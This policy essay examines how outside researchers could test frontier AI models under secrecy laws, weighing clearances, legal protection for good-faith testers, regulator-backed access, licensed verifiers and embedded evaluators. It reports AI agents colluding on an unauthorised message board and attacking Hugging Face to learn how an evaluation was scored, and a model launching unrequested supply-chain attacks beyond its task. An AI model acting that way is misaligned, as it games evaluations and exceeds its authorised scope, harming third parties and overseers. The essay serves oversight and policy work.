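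Each additional user makes a leak or misuse more likely, so developers have some reason to prefer a short list of large, well-defended companies. But that reason applies mainly to people who want to use a model for hacking. A researcher checking whether a developer's test was sound may need only the test and its results.

### What each kind of access can reveal

A researcher using a model through its ordinary interface can check how it responds to the public. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider could test that claim with her own requests, but she could not measure what the model would do without its safeguards. When Anthropic ran hacking tests on Fable 5 with the safeguards set to block, the model made no progress. Someone with only this kind of access might conclude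 that Fable can't hack, although it is the same model as Mythos 5.

By testing a model with its safeguards off, a researcher can estimate what someone would gain by defeating them or by stealing the weights. The estimate can still be too low if some safeguards stay on. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse harmful requests and also runs classifiers to detect misuse. If the company switches off only the classifiers, the model may still refuse a task that it could do.

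Access to a model's internals means access to its weights and to the calculations it performs as it runs. With this access, a researcher could retrain a copy to see how easily retraining removes its refusals, or look for signs that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but developers of closed models have good reason not to send outsiders their weights. They could still let researchers run experiments on the developers' own computers and take away only the results.

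Records and staff can provide information that no experiment on the model can. Logs show what a model did, and test files show whether a developer left an unfavourable result out of its published report. Interviews with staff may reveal why managers released a model despite a warning. The two companies' cyber programmes let people use models but don't give them access to model internals or company records.

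The 30-day storage rule also affects researchers. Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored material and to log each time an employee looks at it, but it can still see the work of researchers who are testing its claims.

### What outsiders found in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a brief independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

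Such counts require detailed records of what the agents did. An agent's motive is less certain, because its written reasoning may not be what produces its behaviour. An outside investigator also has to trust that the company has handed over everything relevant.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in a simulation before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In September The Next Web reported that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in 6.3% of runs.

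OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. On 1 September the company called Astra its most aligned model and said it was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had adapted the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in to test whether the models would go after forbidden targets. Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

Both sets of results could be right. The tasks were different, and the Institute counted completed attacks, which depend on a model's skill as well as on how often it attempts them. For example, if both models had attempted the attack in 40% of runs, success rates of about 73% for Astra and 16% for Sol would produce the Institute's figures. Astra would still be more dangerous than Sol when it went outside its task, which someone who had read only OpenAI's September post would not have expected.

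Outsiders also tested the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic offered rewards for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. Nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours. Other outside testers had not found one either, though the UK Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Another partner tried 30 published techniques, and the model complied with none of its harmful single-message requests.

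Amazon's researchers nevertheless found a way around the safeguards before the June export letter. A thousand hours is only about what 25 people work in a week, and Fable had far more than 25 users as soon as it was public.

### The same findings under a secrecy law

Suppose a law had covered advanced hacking ability before these discoveries. The table shows what would probably have happened to each of them.

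| Finding | Born classified | Statutory category | Case-by-case order |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation | METR's staff would have needed clearances, and officials would have had to release the report | METR could probably have published the counts and causes but not the attack methods | No effect, unless an order covered the records |
| The UK Institute's test of Astra | The law would have needed a way to share secrets with Britain and release the result | Possible if the agency had approved the Institute as a tester | Possible if the order exempted foreign testers |
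| Amazon's way around Fable's safeguards | The researchers might have broken the law by describing it to a colleague without a clearance | They could probably have told Anthropic and the agency but not the public | Possible until an order cut off their access |

Born-classified status would also have affected Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face's server logs were evidence of what those agents could do. Under a strict law, the logs might have been secret as soon as they were recorded, and Hugging Face would have had to get legal advice before warning its users.

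Case-by-case orders would have interfered least with METR, which studied something that had already happened. Such orders are riskier for foreign testers. The June letter to Anthropic, as written, covered the UK Institute, and it is not clear that the later exemption for trusted partners helped any professional model testers.

The FRONTIER Act, before the U.S. Congress since July, would deal with this problem better. Its definition of deployment excludes giving a model to someone else mainly for evaluation. An emergency order that suspended only deployment would therefore let outside testing continue, and officials would learn more about the danger while the order lasted.

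### Ways to let researchers in

#### Clearances

The government could clear outside researchers to study secret models. It has done something similar since 1960 with JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise it on defence problems and write both classified and public reports.

A researcher can get a clearance only if an agency or contractor sponsors her. If the background check took six months, an open-weight model might match the restricted one before she could begin. Officials normally clear only American citizens. They can give limited access to a foreigner with rare expertise, but they seldom do. The citizenship rule would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models.

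Cleared researchers must also submit their writing on the subject for official review before publishing it. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former intelligence officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. A cleared critic might therefore find a serious mistake in a government test and be unable to explain it publicly.

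Security officials would worry that more clearances mean more possible spies, since people with clearances, such as Aldrich Ames, have spied before. The government could limit the risk by clearing a small panel in advance and having it work in secure rooms. This would also remove most of the delay, but a panel that officials choose may contain few people who distrust them.

#### Protection for good-faith testing

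Much useful research needs only a public model and some confidence that the developer won't retaliate. A researcher who defeats a safeguard may break the developer's terms of service and lose her account. She may also worry about laws against computer fraud and bypassing technical protections. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring computer-fraud charges over good-faith security research. But that policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration can change it.

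In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. Congress could turn the promise into a legal right. Anthropic's verification programme shows why testers might want such a right. It forbids any request with stated malicious intent, but a tester may have to pose as a criminal to find out whether a model would help one.

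Criminals could pose as researchers too. To exclude them, Congress could protect only people who promptly report what they find, leave other people's systems alone and don't sell their methods. Under a born-classified law, Congress would also have to protect the report itself, because otherwise a tester could lawfully defeat a safeguard and then commit a crime by telling somebody how they did it.

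The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for the public to report serious incidents. Officials would have to review reports from developers but not those from the public. The channel would cover events such as stolen weights, loss of control and actual harm, so a technique that defeats a safeguard might not qualify until someone had misused it.

#### A right of access

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for data held by the largest online platforms and search engines. A national regulator vets the researchers and, if satisfied, requires the company to provide the data. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also publish their results free of charge. The research must concern risks to society in the Union or the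 company's measures against them.

Under the law, a company has 15 days to object that access would create a significant vulnerability or expose trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to provide what the researchers need. The regulator then decides within another 15 days. A similar American law could, for example, let a university request a hosted copy of a restricted model with some safeguards off, and let the developer offer supervised experiments on its own computers instead.

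Academic groups would benefit more from access approved by a regulator than from any of the developers' current programmes, because the company would no longer choose its own critics. But access to a dangerous model is riskier than access to most platform data, since a dishonest researcher could use the model for an attack. The regulator would therefore have to limit what each project could do and monitor it, as Anthropic already does with its approved users.

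Enforcement may also be slow. The European Commission opened an investigation of the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data under the same article. Developers release several generations of frontier models in that time.

#### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would rely on outside reviewers whom the developer hires. A "large" developer would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety plan. A "very large" one would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its precautions were good enough, including for models it used only internally.

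Verifiers would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. If a verifier discovered that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have a week to report this. It would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce about a failure that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Verifiers' checks would be much more thorough than anything an outsider can do through an interface.

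Reviewers who can see everything would be attractive targets for spies. The bill lets developers require annual auditors to work on the premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. Its rule for verifiers is narrower, allowing only reasonable precautions designed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Details of how a company guards its weights would probably count as confidential business information, but Congress could easily make this explicit. A verifier's report must describe any significant limit on its access, so a developer could not secretly use security as an excuse to withhold access.

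The bill gives verifiers mixed incentives to report safety problems. They have a strong reason to do so because a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and the developer pays for the review.

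If everyone used all the time allowed, the first verifier might start work about 18 months after the bill became law, and the first report might follow six months later. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first one with spare capacity got its licence. Small research groups could take part as specialist subcontractors if they met the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality, but they would check what the verifier asked them to rather than pursue their own questions.

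#### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that third-party evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

An evaluator inside the company could watch tests as they happen and ask staff about a strange result the same afternoon. METR published its account of the unauthorised message board more than six weeks after the attack began. Someone with live access to the evaluation might have noticed the board while the agents were still using it.

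An evaluator stationed inside a company would have an insider's opportunities to steal secrets. Companies already take this risk with their own engineers and could vet evaluators in the same way. Keeping evaluators independent may be harder. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and critics have complained that some grew too close to the people they supervised. Rotating evaluators and paying them from a common fund would help.

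Since these are only pledges, either company could later limit what evaluators see or dismiss them. A useful agreement would specify who chooses the evaluators, what they may publish and whom they can tell if the company ignores them. Under a born-classified law, evaluators would also need clearances, so most foreign evaluators would have to leave.

#### Public summaries

Most people will only ever read a summary, whatever researchers can see. De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. She also wants it to promptly announce and explain any restriction that results from a review. Government practice may be moving toward less disclosure. She wrote that, days after the June executive order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model assessments.

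A rival can learn from even a summary that a capability is achievable, but developers often advertise this themselves. Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 lists a score of 76.3% on one cybersecurity test, up from 61.7% for the previous version. A government statement that the model is good at hacking would add very little. The UK Institute's published results from testing Astra also show that a summary can give success rates without explaining how to carry out the attack.

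Readers can't check a summary against a full report they aren't allowed to see, but a cleared outsider could compare the two and state publicly whether the summary was fair. That would be more useful than the annual report the FRONTIER Act would require from 2028, which would combine and anonymise the incidents. Readers could learn how many incidents there had been but not which companies' models were involved.
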